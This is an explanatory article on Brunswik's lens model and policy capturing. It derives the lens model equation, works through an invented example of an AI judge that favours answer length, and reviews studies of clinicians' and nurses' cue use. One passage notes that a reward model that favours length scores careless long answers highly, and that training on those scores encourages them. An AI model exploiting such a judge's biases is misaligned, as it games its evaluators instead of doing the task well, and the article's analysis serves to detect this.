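# Brunswik's lens model and policy capturing: measuring which cues a judge uses

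## The lens model and policy capturing: terms and origin

The lens model describes how a judge infers something they can't observe directly from things they can. The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) developed it for visual perception, and his student Kenneth Hammond applied it to clinicians' judgements in 1955. Policy capturing is a statistical method from the same period. A researcher collects many verdicts from one judge and fits an equation to them, usually a weighted sum of each case's features, to estimate how much each feature influenced the verdicts. Psychologists have used both methods to study doctors, weather forecasters, teachers and accountants, and they apply equally well to AI systems that grade other AI systems' work.

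A doctor might know each patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking status and family history, and estimate the patient's risk of a heart attack within ten years. These five findings are the *cues*, observable features of a case that may be related to the criterion, to the doctor's estimate, or to both. The *criterion* is the true state or outcome that the judgement should track. Here it is whether the patient will have a heart attack within ten years, which nobody knows when the doctor makes the estimate. The estimate is the *judgement*, and whoever or whatever produces it is the *judge*.

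Suppose a researcher follows two hundred such patients for ten years and computes correlations. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.) The correlation between blood pressure and heart attacks is the *cue validity* of blood pressure. The correlation between blood pressure and the doctor's estimates is its *cue utilisation*. The correlation between the estimates and the heart attacks is the doctor's *achievement*. A cue's validity and utilisation can differ. For example, smoking might predict heart attacks well among these patients and family history hardly at all, while the doctor's estimates vary strongly with family history and barely with smoking. The doctor's achievement would then be low, but only comparing each cue's validity with its utilisation would show why.

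### The diagram

The model's diagram looks like light passing through a convex lens. Lines fan out from the criterion, a point on the left, to a column of cues in the middle, and each line represents the validity of one cue. A second set of lines, representing utilisation, runs from the cues to the judgement, a point on the right. A long arc joins the criterion and the judgement and represents achievement. The modern version, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues describe in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, also has lines between the cues because cues usually correlate with one another. For example, the doctor's older patients tend to have higher blood pressure.

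Brunswik's own drawing had extra rays for "stray causes" and "stray effects". Stray causes are things other than the criterion that affect the cues, as when a nervous patient's blood pressure goes up in the surgery. Stray effects are influences on the judge's estimate other than the cues, such as fatigue. The idea of the lens came first from Fritz Heider, a colleague of Brunswik, who sketched it in private notebooks. Kaufmann and colleagues note that measurement was central for Brunswik but of little concern to Heider. Because the two halves of the diagram have the same form, a researcher can put a number on every line and compare the validities with the utilisations.

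### Fallible cues that stand in for one another

Brunswik called the theory behind the diagram *probabilistic functionalism*. It concerns how well an organism perceives or attains the things that matter to it when the evidence is uncertain. His main examples came from vision. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the retina, so a perceiver has to allow for distance, and the cues to distance are fallible too. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) gives some early figures from Stanford Seidner, who picked random points in magazine photographs and compared their appearance with their actual distance. The correlation with distance was about 0.6 for a point's height in the picture, about 0.4 for the number of objects between two points, and about 0.2 for brightness. Seidner had only 75 instances from 12 pictures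 for each cue, and Brunswik expected the numbers to change. Cues to a person's character or intellect were much weaker. One of the best-established correlations, between body height and IQ, was only 0.10 or 0.15.

A judge can still do well with several weak cues because the cues carry some of the same information. If one is missing or misleading, another can take its place. For example, if a patient doesn't know their family's medical history, a doctor can use cholesterol and blood pressure to learn part of what that history would have shown. Brunswik borrowed a behaviourist's term for this, *vicarious functioning*, and likened it to redundancy in Claude Shannon's theory of communication, where sending a message in more than one form makes it more likely to get through a noisy channel.

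The best evidence came from a survey that Brunswik published in 1944. A recorder stopped a university student during her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she happened to be looking at, and then measured it. Across 93 such situations, her estimates correlated about 0.99 with the true sizes, both on a logarithmic scale. The size of the retinal image correlated only 0.70 with true size, so she did far better than that cue alone would have allowed. Brunswik granted that the enormous range of objects partly explains the 0.99. The largest was about 100,000 times the size of the smallest, and in such a sample even a threefold error barely lowers the correlation.

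Brunswik thought a perceiver would ideally rely on cues in the order of their validity. But he allowed that a valid cue may go unused, and that a judge may rely on a cue more than its validity warrants, as he thought probably happens "in many of the social stereotypes". Even a sensible cue sometimes misleads. *A Maverick Reclaimed*, in Science News, recounts Brunswik's 1934 observation that people gave larger estimates of the size of coins when told the coins were worth more. Valuable coins do tend to be larger, but an American dime is smaller than a nickel.

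### Sampling cases as well as people

If cues are fallible and can replace one another, how a judge uses them will depend on how they correlate in the judge's environment. The usual laboratory experiment removes those correlations. It either varies one thing and holds the rest constant, or crosses several variables so that every value of one occurs equally often with every value of the others. One of Brunswik's examples was a study of rats pulling strings, which crossed five variables at three levels each and used one rat for each of the 243 combinations, leaving the variables uncorrelated. Brunswik instead proposed *representative design*, in which the researcher draws cases at random from the surroundings to which the results should apply, much as a pollster draws voters, so that the cues vary and correlate as they do there.

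Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, describes ordinary practice as a double standard. Psychologists sampled their subjects carefully but generalised freely from whatever situations they put those subjects in. Studies of how accurately people judge others might use several hundred judges but, all too often, only one person for them to judge.

The neglect had practical consequences. During the Second World War, the medical examination of American recruits included a test of depth perception in which the recruit lined up two or three rods. The test removed nearly every cue to depth except the difference between the two eyes' views. Brunswik thought it unsurprising that scores on it had no appreciable correlation with how well flyers landed an aeroplane, a task with quite different cues.

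A cue's validity depends on the population of cases in which it is measured. In Brunswik's size survey, the correlation between retinal size and true size fell from 0.70 to 0.14 when he left out objects smaller than ten centimetres. Similarly, smoking may predict heart attacks well in a general practice but be useless as a cue in a clinic where every patient smokes.

Representative design never became standard. Brunswik admitted that the survey had taken "an almost inordinate amount of working time". Many experimenters objected that nobody can sample situations, or said that they did not want to generalise beyond the laboratory. Even Hammond, its most persistent advocate, admitted that he did not always practise it. The same dispute applies to the artificial cases used in much policy capturing.

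### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Brunswik called cue validity *ecological validity*, a term that has caused much confusion. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, point out that it originally meant the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Most psychologists now use it to mean how far an experiment resembles real life or generalises to it, and the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* opens its entry with that later sense. Hammond considered the change a corruption. He found it ironic because people who demand "ecological validity" are vaguely asking for the representative design that their profession had dismissed. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and "Ecological Validity"*, credits the later sense to the psychologist Martin Orne and accepts both senses, arguing that the validity of the cues in an experiment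 determines whether the experiment is valid in Orne's sense.

In practice, realistic settings and valid cues can still occur separately. A computer screen that lists five findings from real patients' records looks nothing like a consulting room, but it preserves the validity of every cue. Actors who recite invented symptoms in a real consulting room may not preserve the validity of any cue.

### From corn judges to the Air Force

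Statistical models of judgement are older than the lens model. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, know of no linear model of judgement earlier than one Henry A. Wallace published in 1923. Wallace, an Iowa corn breeder who later became vice-president of the United States, analysed how experienced corn judges rated ears by their visible features. Farmers want seed that yields well, but they cannot see yield directly by looking at an ear. Wallace had already run experiments on the family farm to test whether the approved methods of choosing seed corn worked.

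Wallace's analysis and Brunswik's theory were unconnected until others began to fit linear equations within the lens. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe Hammond's 1955 paper as the turning point. In a study by Hammond's student Todd, ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test served as the criterion. The median achievement was 0.47. Hammond then fitted an equation to each clinician's estimates for half of the patients, using four cues from the inkblot test, and predicted that clinician's estimates for the other half. The median correlation between predicted and actual estimates was 0.85, so a weighted sum of cues predicted the clinicians' estimates far better than those estimates predicted IQ. The weights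 also showed that some clinicians relied on cues with no validity and others neglected valid ones.

Paul Hoffman used the same kind of equation in 1960 but warned that it may reproduce a judge's verdicts without describing how the judge reached them.

The phrase "policy capturing" comes from the US Air Force's personnel laboratory at Lackland in Texas. Joe Ward, who worked there, recalls how it arose in a piece published by the Brunswik Society, *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"* (2022). In the 1950s the laboratory wanted to assign people to jobs so as to maximise their total value to the Air Force. The mathematics existed, but it required a value for each person in each job, and everyone objected that no such values were available. Ward and his colleagues replied that the Air Force could then do without its job counsellors and assign people at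 random. Since the counsellors were presumably doing some good, the researchers proposed to capture the counsellors' "policy" in a regression equation and use its predictions as the missing values. The term was in print by the early 1960s.

"Judgement analysis" came out of the same laboratory at about the same time, and for decades most people treated the two names as synonyms. Thomas Stewart, a leading figure in the Brunswikian school, later tried to separate them. He described policy capturing as just regression applied to verdicts, with no theory and usually no criterion, whereas judgement analysis models both sides of the lens on a task the judge knows, with representative cases. Ray Cooksey, who wrote the standard textbook, agreed but admitted that he had called one of its chapters "Capturing Judgment Policies". James Naylor, who had worked with the laboratory in the 1960s, objected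 that judgement analysis had originally meant a specific technique for grouping raters with similar policies. The distinction has not really caught on. Even Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) introduce judgement analysis as "sometimes called" policy capturing. The older phrase, policy capturing, is useful in its plain sense of estimating a judge's cue weights by regressing many verdicts on the cues.

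In that sense policy capturing needs no criterion. Another of Hammond's students, Herring, asked clinicians to predict from psychological tests how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. No objective measure of the response was available to check the predictions, so Hammond compared the equation for a medical doctor with the equation for a psychologist. Dhami and Mumpower call this the single-system design, since it keeps only the judge's half of the lens, and they report that it has become the most common version. Researchers often have to use it because the outcome lies in the future, the cases are hypothetical, or the question has no definitive answer. The method still measures the weight each judge gives each cue. It can therefore show that two doctors disagree because one uses a cue the other ignores, but it can't show which doctor is right.

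### Judges that are models

Some judges are now machine-learning models. A *reward model* learns from preference labels, typically people's choices between two responses, to score any response. Developers use its scores to train another model. An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to grade or compare responses or cases. Both return verdicts on cases, so a researcher can regress those verdicts on cues, as Hammond did with the clinicians' verdicts.

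AI judges may base their verdicts on features that merely accompany quality, a worry that a corn breeder would have recognised. Careful answers to a hard question tend to be long, so a reward model whose scores rise with length will look sensible on most ordinary responses. But it will also score long, careless responses highly, and training a model on those scores encourages it to produce them. High achievement on ordinary cases therefore doesn't show whether the verdicts follow the features that justify them, and many of the things people ask AI judges to grade have no agreed criterion from which to compute achievement.

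## The lens model equation, derived and worked through

The lens model equation separates how much accuracy a judge loses by weighting the cues badly, how much by being inconsistent, and how much because the cues are poor. Comparing the validities and utilisations, ten numbers for five cues, doesn't separate these losses. The equation breaks achievement into four quantities, all of which a researcher can compute from one set of cases.

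Hursch, Hammond and Hursch published the first version of the equation in 1964, but the form in use today came from a reviewer of their manuscript. Thomas Stewart tells the story in the Brunswik Society's *Newsletter 2004, Volume 19* (2004). The journal's editor sent the manuscript to Ledyard Tucker, a specialist in the mathematics of psychological measurement. Tucker found nothing wrong with it, but worked out a simpler equation to help the authors. Hammond was impressed and urged the editor to publish the review. Tucker rewrote the review around the quantity now called G, and it appeared in the same journal later that year.

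### Two regressions on the same cues

Suppose a researcher has a set of cases, each with cues X₁ to X_k, a criterion value Y_e and a judgement Y_s. The subscripts stand for "environment" and "subject". The researcher fits two regressions, one for each side of the lens:

Y_e = b_e1·X₁ + … + b_ek·X_k + U_e

Y_s = b_s1·X₁ + … + b_sk·X_k + U_s

The b's in the second equation are the judge's *captured weights*. In each equation, the weighted sum of the cues is the model's prediction, P_e or P_s, and U is the residual, the actual value minus the prediction. We fit the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. To keep the algebra short, we assume every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

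Four correlations follow from the two regressions:

- *Environmental predictability*, R_e, is the correlation between the criterion and its prediction P_e.
- *Consistency*, R_s, is the correlation between the judgements and their prediction P_s.
- *Matching*, G, is the correlation between the two predictions.
- *Residual agreement*, C, is the correlation between the two residuals.

### The derivation

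For standardised variables, a correlation is the same thing as a covariance, the average product of the two variables. Achievement, r_a, is therefore the covariance of Y_e and Y_s. Replacing each with its prediction plus its residual gives four terms:

r_a = cov(P_e, P_s) + cov(P_e, U_s) + cov(U_e, P_s) + cov(U_e, U_s)

The two middle terms are zero because least squares leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every cue in the regression. If the judge's residuals, U_s, did correlate with a cue such as length, a small change to the weight on length would reduce the squared error, so the weights could not have been the best ones. P_e is a weighted sum of the same cues, so it can't correlate with U_s either. For the same reason, U_e can't correlate with P_s.

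A covariance equals a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so the remaining task is to find the standard deviations. The correlation between Y_e and P_e is cov(P_e + U_e, P_e) divided by the standard deviation of P_e. Since U_e and P_e are uncorrelated, this is the variance of P_e divided by its standard deviation, which is just its standard deviation. In other words, P_e has a standard deviation of R_e. The total variance is 1, which leaves 1 − R_e² for the residual. The judge's side works in the same way, and the result is

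r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The lens model equation is an identity. It holds for any data, even if the judge or the world is not linear, as long as the researcher fits both regressions by ordinary least squares to the same cases with the same cues. It stops being exact if the researcher drops a cue from only one regression, shrinks the weights to avoid overfitting, or applies the fitted weights to new cases. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends it to pairs of systems that use different cues.

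Y_e can also be a second person's judgements rather than the truth, as in research on conflict by Hammond and others. The equation then splits the agreement between two judges into the match between their policies and the consistency of each. A researcher can do the same with an AI judge and a human rater when the task has no agreed criterion.

### What the four quantities measure

If C is zero, no judge's achievement can exceed R_e, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the listed cues. A low R_e can mean that the cues carry little information about the criterion, or that they carry information that a weighted sum misses.

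G is 1 when the two weighted sums have a perfect positive correlation, and negative when the judge mostly uses the cues the wrong way round. Because G compares predictions, it can be high even when the weights are quite different, if the cues are strongly correlated.

A judge can have a low R_s because it is unreliable or because its rule isn't a weighted sum of the listed cues. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe R_s as reliability, the extent to which a judge reaches the same decision from the same information, which covers only the first cause. For example, a judge might prefer medium-length answers and mark down short and long ones equally. If lengths are spread symmetrically around the middle, a linear regression on length will give an R_s of zero, even if the judge is perfectly consistent.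 A judge that gives high marks only to answers that are both correct and polite will also have an R_s below 1. In the Brunswik Society's introduction to the lens model, Kaufmann and colleagues warn that with such non-additive rules the importance of a single cue may be impossible to assess.

A change of policy has a similar effect. Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, object that the equation can't show when a judge changes how it uses the cues, since each regression has one set of weights for all the cases. Suppose a judge uses only one cue for the first half of the cases and only a second, uncorrelated cue for the other half. The regression will give each cue a weight of 0.5, and R_s will be 0.71 even though the judge made no random errors.

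Showing the judge some cases twice distinguishes random error from a missed rule, because only random error makes the repeated verdicts differ. A reward model always gives the same score to the same prompt and response, so if its R_s is below 1, the cause must be an unlisted cue or a rule that isn't linear.

R_s can also be too high. With 20 cases and five cues, a regression of random verdicts on the cues will explain, on average, 5/19 (about 26%) of their variance, which gives an R_s of about 0.5.

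C measures whether the judge and the criterion depart from their models in the same direction on the same cases. They might do so because of an omitted cue. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient is breathless, and breathlessness may predict heart attacks, but the researcher never recorded it. C will then be positive because the doctor uses a cue that the regressions omit. A shared nonlinearity has the same effect, as when risk rises steeply above a certain blood pressure and the doctor's estimates do too. C can also differ from zero by chance. With 20 cases and five cues, two sets of pure noise will often correlate at about 0.25 or −0.25. C is usually small, averaging 0.05 in the studies collected in *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007). But a C of zero doesn't prove that the judge's rule is linear, because the rule might be nonlinear in a way that has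 nothing to do with the criterion.

### Replacing the judge with its model

Since P_s is a formula, a researcher can use it to make the judgements in the judge's place. This is the *model of the judge*, which the older literature calls "bootstrapping". Its accuracy is the correlation between P_s and the criterion. Because U_e is uncorrelated with P_s, that correlation is cov(P_e, P_s) divided by the standard deviation of P_s. This equals G·R_e·R_s / R_s, which simplifies to G·R_e.

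Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann describe the model as a judge with perfect consistency, which amounts to setting R_s to 1 in the equation. This also removes the term that contains C, so the model discards everything the regression didn't explain, which may include knowledge as well as noise. The model also keeps the judge's weights, including the bad ones. G·R_e is estimated from the cases that produced the weights, so it tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can really test the model.

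### A judge that likes length

In this invented example, an AI judge scores answers to factual questions using two standardised cues, correctness and length. The cues correlate 0.4 because correct answers tend to be longer. The criterion is the answer's true quality, which has weights of 0.7 on correctness and 0 on length. The judge's weights are 0.4 on correctness and 0.6 on length. We assume C is zero.

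Only correctness contributes to the criterion's prediction, so R_e is 0.70. The variance of the judge's prediction is

0.4² + 0.6² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.712

where the last 0.4 is the correlation between the cues. R_s is the square root of 0.712, or about 0.84, and the judge's noise has a variance of 1 − 0.712 = 0.288. The covariance of the two predictions is 0.7 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.448. Dividing by both standard deviations gives G = 0.448 / (0.70 × 0.84), or about 0.76. Achievement is then

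r_a = 0.76 × 0.70 × 0.84 ≈ 0.45

The model of the judge reaches 0.76 × 0.70 ≈ 0.53, which is better than the judge but well below the 0.70 someone could get by looking only at correctness.

The judge would beat its own model if C were above 0.22. The two square roots in the equation multiply to 0.38 here, so a C of 0.2 would add about 0.08 to achievement.

Suppose a second judge ignores length and gives correctness a weight of 0.64, but is much noisier. Its G is 1 and its R_s is 0.64, so its achievement is also 0.45. The two judges are equally accurate on these answers, but they need different remedies. If the noise is independent each time, averaging four verdicts per answer would raise the noisier judge's achievement to 0.60, but would raise that of the judge that favors length only to 0.51. Averaging more verdicts would never raise the latter above 0.53.

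The example can also show the effect of omitting a cue. Suppose the researcher measured length but not correctness. Because the only cue has a positive weight on both sides, both predictions are positive multiples of it, and G is automatically 1. R_e falls to 0.28 and R_s to 0.76, and their product accounts for only 0.21 of the achievement of 0.45. The remainder comes from the term containing C, which rises from 0 to 0.38. A careless reader could take the G of 1 to mean that the judge's policy matches the environment perfectly.

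### Correlations and regression weights

Length has a weight of zero in the criterion's regression, but it correlates 0.28 with the criterion (0.7 × 0.4), so longer answers are more often correct. Whether length is a valid cue depends on whether validity means the correlation or the regression weight.

That depends on what else the judge knows. The correlation measures how well length predicts quality for someone who knows nothing else about the answer. The regression weight measures what length adds once the judge knows whether the answer is correct, which here is nothing. Brunswik's validities were correlations, which suit a perceiver who may have to rely on whichever cue is available. A judge that has all the cues and can read them accurately has no reason to give length any weight.

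The same distinction applies to utilisation:

| | Correlation with criterion | Weight in criterion model | Correlation with judgements | Weight in judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Length | 0.28 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The second judge gives length no weight, but its scores still correlate 0.26 with length because it rewards correctness and correct answers tend to be longer. A correlation between an AI judge's scores and answer length is therefore weak evidence that the judge rewards length. The researcher has to compare equally correct answers, which a regression does statistically.

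Regression weights have weaknesses too. They depend on which cues the researcher includes, so leaving out correctness raises the criterion's weight on length from 0 to 0.28. They also become imprecise when cues correlate strongly. A correlation of 0.4 between two cues makes the standard errors of their weights about 9% larger than with uncorrelated cues, but a correlation of 0.9 more than doubles them.

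### The same judge on different answers

Suppose the judge now scores a new batch of answers in which length and correctness are unrelated. Its weights are still 0.4 and 0.6, the variance of its noise is still 0.288, and quality depends on correctness as before. The variance of its prediction falls to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and the variance of its scores to 0.808. The covariance between scores and quality falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Achievement is 0.28 / √0.808, or about 0.31.

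The judge hasn't changed. Its preference for longer answers helped somewhat on the old answers, where longer ones were correct more often, but on the new answers it only adds irrelevant variation to the judgments. The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations between the cues.

| Correlation between length and correctness | G | R_s | Achievement | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
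| 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

At a correlation of −0.67 the judge's achievement would be zero. The noisy judge that ignores length would stay at 0.45 in every row.

If a judge relies on a correlate of quality, the strength of that correlation limits the judge's accuracy, and training another model on the judge's scores could well weaken the correlation.

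Even R_s, which sounds like a trait of the judge, drifts down the table. The noise stays the same while the predictions vary less, so noise makes up a larger share of the scores. G depends on the cases too, which is easiest to see in matrix notation. If Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances of the cues, and b_e and b_s are the two lists of weights, then

G = b_eᵀΣb_s / √(b_eᵀΣb_e · b_sᵀΣb_s)

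and a change in Σ changes G even if both lists of weights stay put. Castellan (1973), in *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, set out the model in matrix form without standardising the variables. This matters when comparing batches. The standard deviation of the judge's scores falls from 1 to 0.90 in the new batch, so anyone who standardised each batch separately would find that the weight on length had risen from 0.60 to 0.67, and might conclude that the judge had come to like length more.

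### Yes-or-no verdicts and choices between two answers

Many verdicts are choices between two options rather than scores. A nurse decides whether a patient is at risk, and an AI judge often picks the better of two answers. The usual tool for a yes-or-no verdict is *logistic regression*, which models the logarithm of the odds of a "yes" as a weighted sum of the cues. The predicted probability follows an S-shaped curve and stays between 0 and 1.

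For choices between two answers, the researcher uses the differences between their cues. Suppose the judge privately scores each answer as before and picks the higher score. The probability that it picks answer A over answer B then depends on how far A exceeds B on each cue:

log odds of choosing A = a + b₁·(X_A1 − X_B1) + … + b_k·(X_Ak − X_Bk)

Anything the two answers share, such as the difficulty of the question, cancels out. If A is always the answer the judge sees first, the constant a measures any preference for the first position.

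With normally distributed noise, the judge that likes length would choose the longer of two equally correct answers 79% of the time if their lengths differed by one standard deviation. If one answer were a standard deviation more correct but a standard deviation shorter, the judge would choose it only 40% of the time. (Normal noise strictly calls for probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression that gives nearly the same probabilities.)

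Hogarth and Karelaia show how to convert achievement (r_a) into a percentage of correct choices. If scores and criterion are normally distributed and the two options are a random pair, the proportion correct is ½ + arcsin(r_a)/π. For the example judge, this gives 65% when the cues correlate 0.4 and 60% when they are unrelated. Always choosing the longer answer would give 59% and 50%, respectively. The conversion helps prevent comparisons between unlike numbers. If the researcher codes each choice and each correct answer as 0 or 1 and correlates those instead, 65% correct gives an achievement of only 0.30, compared with 0.45 for the same judge using the original scores.

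The decomposition becomes messier with logistic regression. The residuals are still uncorrelated with each cue, but a predicted probability is a curved function of the cues, so one side's residuals can correlate with the other side's predictions. The cross terms that vanished from the derivation come back. Yang, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements*, use a version with four terms:

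r_a = G·S_e·S_s + C₁·T_e·T_s + C₂·S_e·T_s + C₃·T_e·S_s

For each side, S is the standard deviation of the predicted values divided by that of the actual values, and T is the same ratio for the residuals. S replaces R, and T replaces √(1 − R²). C₁ is the original C, C₂ is the correlation between the predicted criterion values and the judge's residuals, and C₃ is the correlation between the criterion's residuals and the predicted judgments.

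Yang and colleagues applied this to 97 nurses and nursing students, who judged from written descriptions of 20 real patients, five of them shown twice, whether each was at risk of deteriorating. Average achievement was 0.55 and average G was 0.72. C₂ averaged only 0.01, but C₃ averaged 0.075, slightly more than C₁ at 0.06, so leaving out the cross terms would have missed part of the nurses' accuracy. The median S_s, which measures how well the model reproduced a nurse's verdicts, was implausibly high at 0.999, since the nurses' verdicts on the repeated patients correlated only 0.78. With four cues and only 20 patients, the regressions were prone to overfitting. The cues also overlapped so much that Yang and colleagues had already left out a fifth, the patient's level of consciousness.

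The cross terms grow in magnitude if the researcher rounds predicted probabilities to yes or no. In the Brunswik Society's newsletter, Robert Hamm describes fitting logistic models to data from 240 men. The judgement was each man's intention to have prostate cancer screening, and the criterion was whether he had it. The cross terms were negligible when Hamm used the predicted probabilities, but when he rounded them, G fell and the cross terms became clearly negative.

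A researcher can avoid the cross terms by coding the verdicts as 0 and 1 and using ordinary least squares. The original equation then holds exactly, but some predicted probabilities fall below 0 or above 1. *Alternative Lens Model Equations for Dichotomous Judgments about Dichotomous Criteria* (2016) compares this approach with the logistic one and with two others that use the judges' confidence ratings. The modelled cues accounted for the largest share of achievement in the logistic version, but that version was also more vulnerable to correlated cues when there were few cases, so some of its advantage may be due to overfitting. For up to a quarter of the participants, which cue mattered most depended on the method.

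## What regressions on real cases show about human experts

To study how experts use cues on real cases, a researcher picks past patients, borrowers or prisoners whose outcomes are already known, shows each judge what the records contained before the outcome, and collects a verdict on every case. The researcher then fits the lens model's two regressions, one to the outcomes and one to the verdicts. Each judge's verdicts need a separate regression because judges can disagree. If half of them take a cue as a good sign and half take it as a bad one, a pooled regression will give it a weight near zero, even though every judge uses it.

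Most of these studies use written summaries of the cases. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) covers 35 studies with 52 judgement tasks, which used from 2 to 64 cues. In a few studies the experts examined the evidence itself, and one of those produced perhaps the most discouraging result.

### Pathologists and Hodgkin's disease

In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They coded nine features of each slide and rated the overall severity of the disease. The criterion was the number of months each patient survived. Kaufmann and colleagues list the achievement as −0.001, so the severity ratings did not predict survival.

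In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes recounts that the features the pathologists had coded from the slides did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a regression. The pathologists could evidently see what mattered, but they didn't combine it into overall ratings that tracked survival.

The lens model equation helps explain the failure. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that replacing the pathologists with perfectly consistent models of their judgments would have changed accuracy by −0.01, so inconsistency can't have been the problem. The models' accuracy, G·R_e, was therefore also about zero, and since the features did predict survival, G must have been close to zero. The term containing C was negligible too, so there is no sign that the pathologists benefited from features they hadn't coded.

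The pathologists judged severity, but survival also depends on things like a patient's age and treatment. Kaufmann and colleagues note that achievement will look too low if the judgement and the criterion measure somewhat different things. But that would explain a weak correlation better than a correlation of zero, given that the same features predicted survival. The better reason for caution is that there were only three pathologists.

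### Nurses and five vital signs

Yang and Thompson (2016) compared how nurses used each cue with how that cue related to patients' outcomes in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*. The participants were the 97 nurses and nursing students mentioned earlier, whose achievement was 0.55. The patients came from a file of 673 emergency admissions, and a patient counted as "at risk" if they later died, needed resuscitation or went into intensive care. The participants judged each patient twice, first from a written description and then from a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor.

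Yang and Thompson took the absolute value of each vital sign's correlation with the outcome and divided it by the total for all five signs, so that the shares add up to 1. They did the same for the signs' correlations with each participant's verdicts.

| Vital sign | Share for the outcome | Median share for verdicts, written cases | Median share for verdicts, mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiration rate | 0.320 | 0.275 | 0.280 |
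| Consciousness level | 0.301 | 0.245 | 0.236 |
| Heart rate | 0.248 | 0.265 | no significant difference from outcome |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.079 | 0.057 | 0.058 |
| Temperature | 0.052 | 0.149 | 0.158 |

By this measure the participants underused respiration rate, consciousness and blood pressure, and gave temperature about three times the right share. On the written cases they also slightly overused heart rate. Experience didn't clearly help. On the written cases, experienced nurses were closer than students to the right share for consciousness (0.259 against 0.240) but further from it for respiration rate (0.247 against 0.278). Yang and colleagues found that the two groups were equally accurate.

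The result for temperature is weaker than it looks, because the shares come from correlations rather than regression weights. If feverish patients have fast pulses, a nurse who reacts only to heart rate will seem to use temperature too. Yang and Thompson also fitted logistic regressions to everyone's verdicts together, adding one cue at a time. Heart rate, respiration rate and consciousness predicted the verdicts on the written cases well, and adding temperature made no difference. Nurses who used temperature in opposite ways could cancel each other out in the pooled model, but the result gives little support to the idea that nurses in general relied on temperature too much.

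Respiration rate also looks different with regression weights. In the earlier analysis by Yang and colleagues, which left out consciousness, it had nearly the same share in the model of the outcome (0.59) as in the average model of the verdicts on written cases (0.57).

Another problem is that the outcome column rests on only 20 different patients, ten chosen from those who deteriorated and ten from those who didn't. A moderate correlation in a sample of 20 has a standard error of about 0.2. Yang and Thompson's significance tests compare 97 people with the outcome's shares as if those shares were exact, so they allow for variation among nurses but not among patients, a double standard that Hammond complained about.

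### The averages

Two teams have averaged the lens model's components over many studies. Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper used 259 tasks from 78 papers written between 1954 and 2006. On average, each task had 19 participants, who made 88 judgements each. A revised version, published in 2008, used 249 tasks from 86 papers, so its averages may differ. The table gives averages from the working paper.

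| | Tasks | Achievement (r_a) | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory | 208 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Field | 48 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 27 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The first row is weak evidence about experts at work, because most of the tasks took place in laboratories, most of the judges were novices, and in 186 of the tasks people could practise over repeated blocks of trials. In the 67 tasks without such practice, achievement averaged only 0.44.

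Field studies differ from laboratory studies mainly in G, partly because real cases come with more cues. Every field task had more than three cues, but only about a quarter of the laboratory tasks did. When Karelaia and Hogarth looked only at tasks with more than three cues, the difference in G was no longer significant.

Kaufmann and colleagues came closer to ordinary working conditions by excluding every study in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. The remaining 31 studies covered 49 tasks and 1,055 judges, with an average achievement of 0.39. Correcting for measurement error and for continuous quantities that researchers had split into two categories raised this to 0.45.

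The higher figure isn't obviously the better description. Part of the correction removes the effect of the judges' own unreliability, so the corrected figure estimates how well they would do if they always gave the same answer to the same case. Where a study of doctors didn't report reliability, Kaufmann and colleagues assumed that two judgements of the same case correlate 0.73. The uncorrected figure applies to the answers doctors actually give their patients.

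Before correction, achievement was 0.22 in psychology, 0.39 in education, 0.40 in medicine and 0.50 in business. This ranking is fragile because students in two forecasting studies, who reached 0.98 and 0.84, raised the business average considerably. Business professionals averaged 0.36. Among experts alone, achievement in psychology was only 0.10. Most of those experts were predicting violence. In one study, psychologists and case managers predicting which of 33 prison inmates would become violent had an achievement of −0.01.

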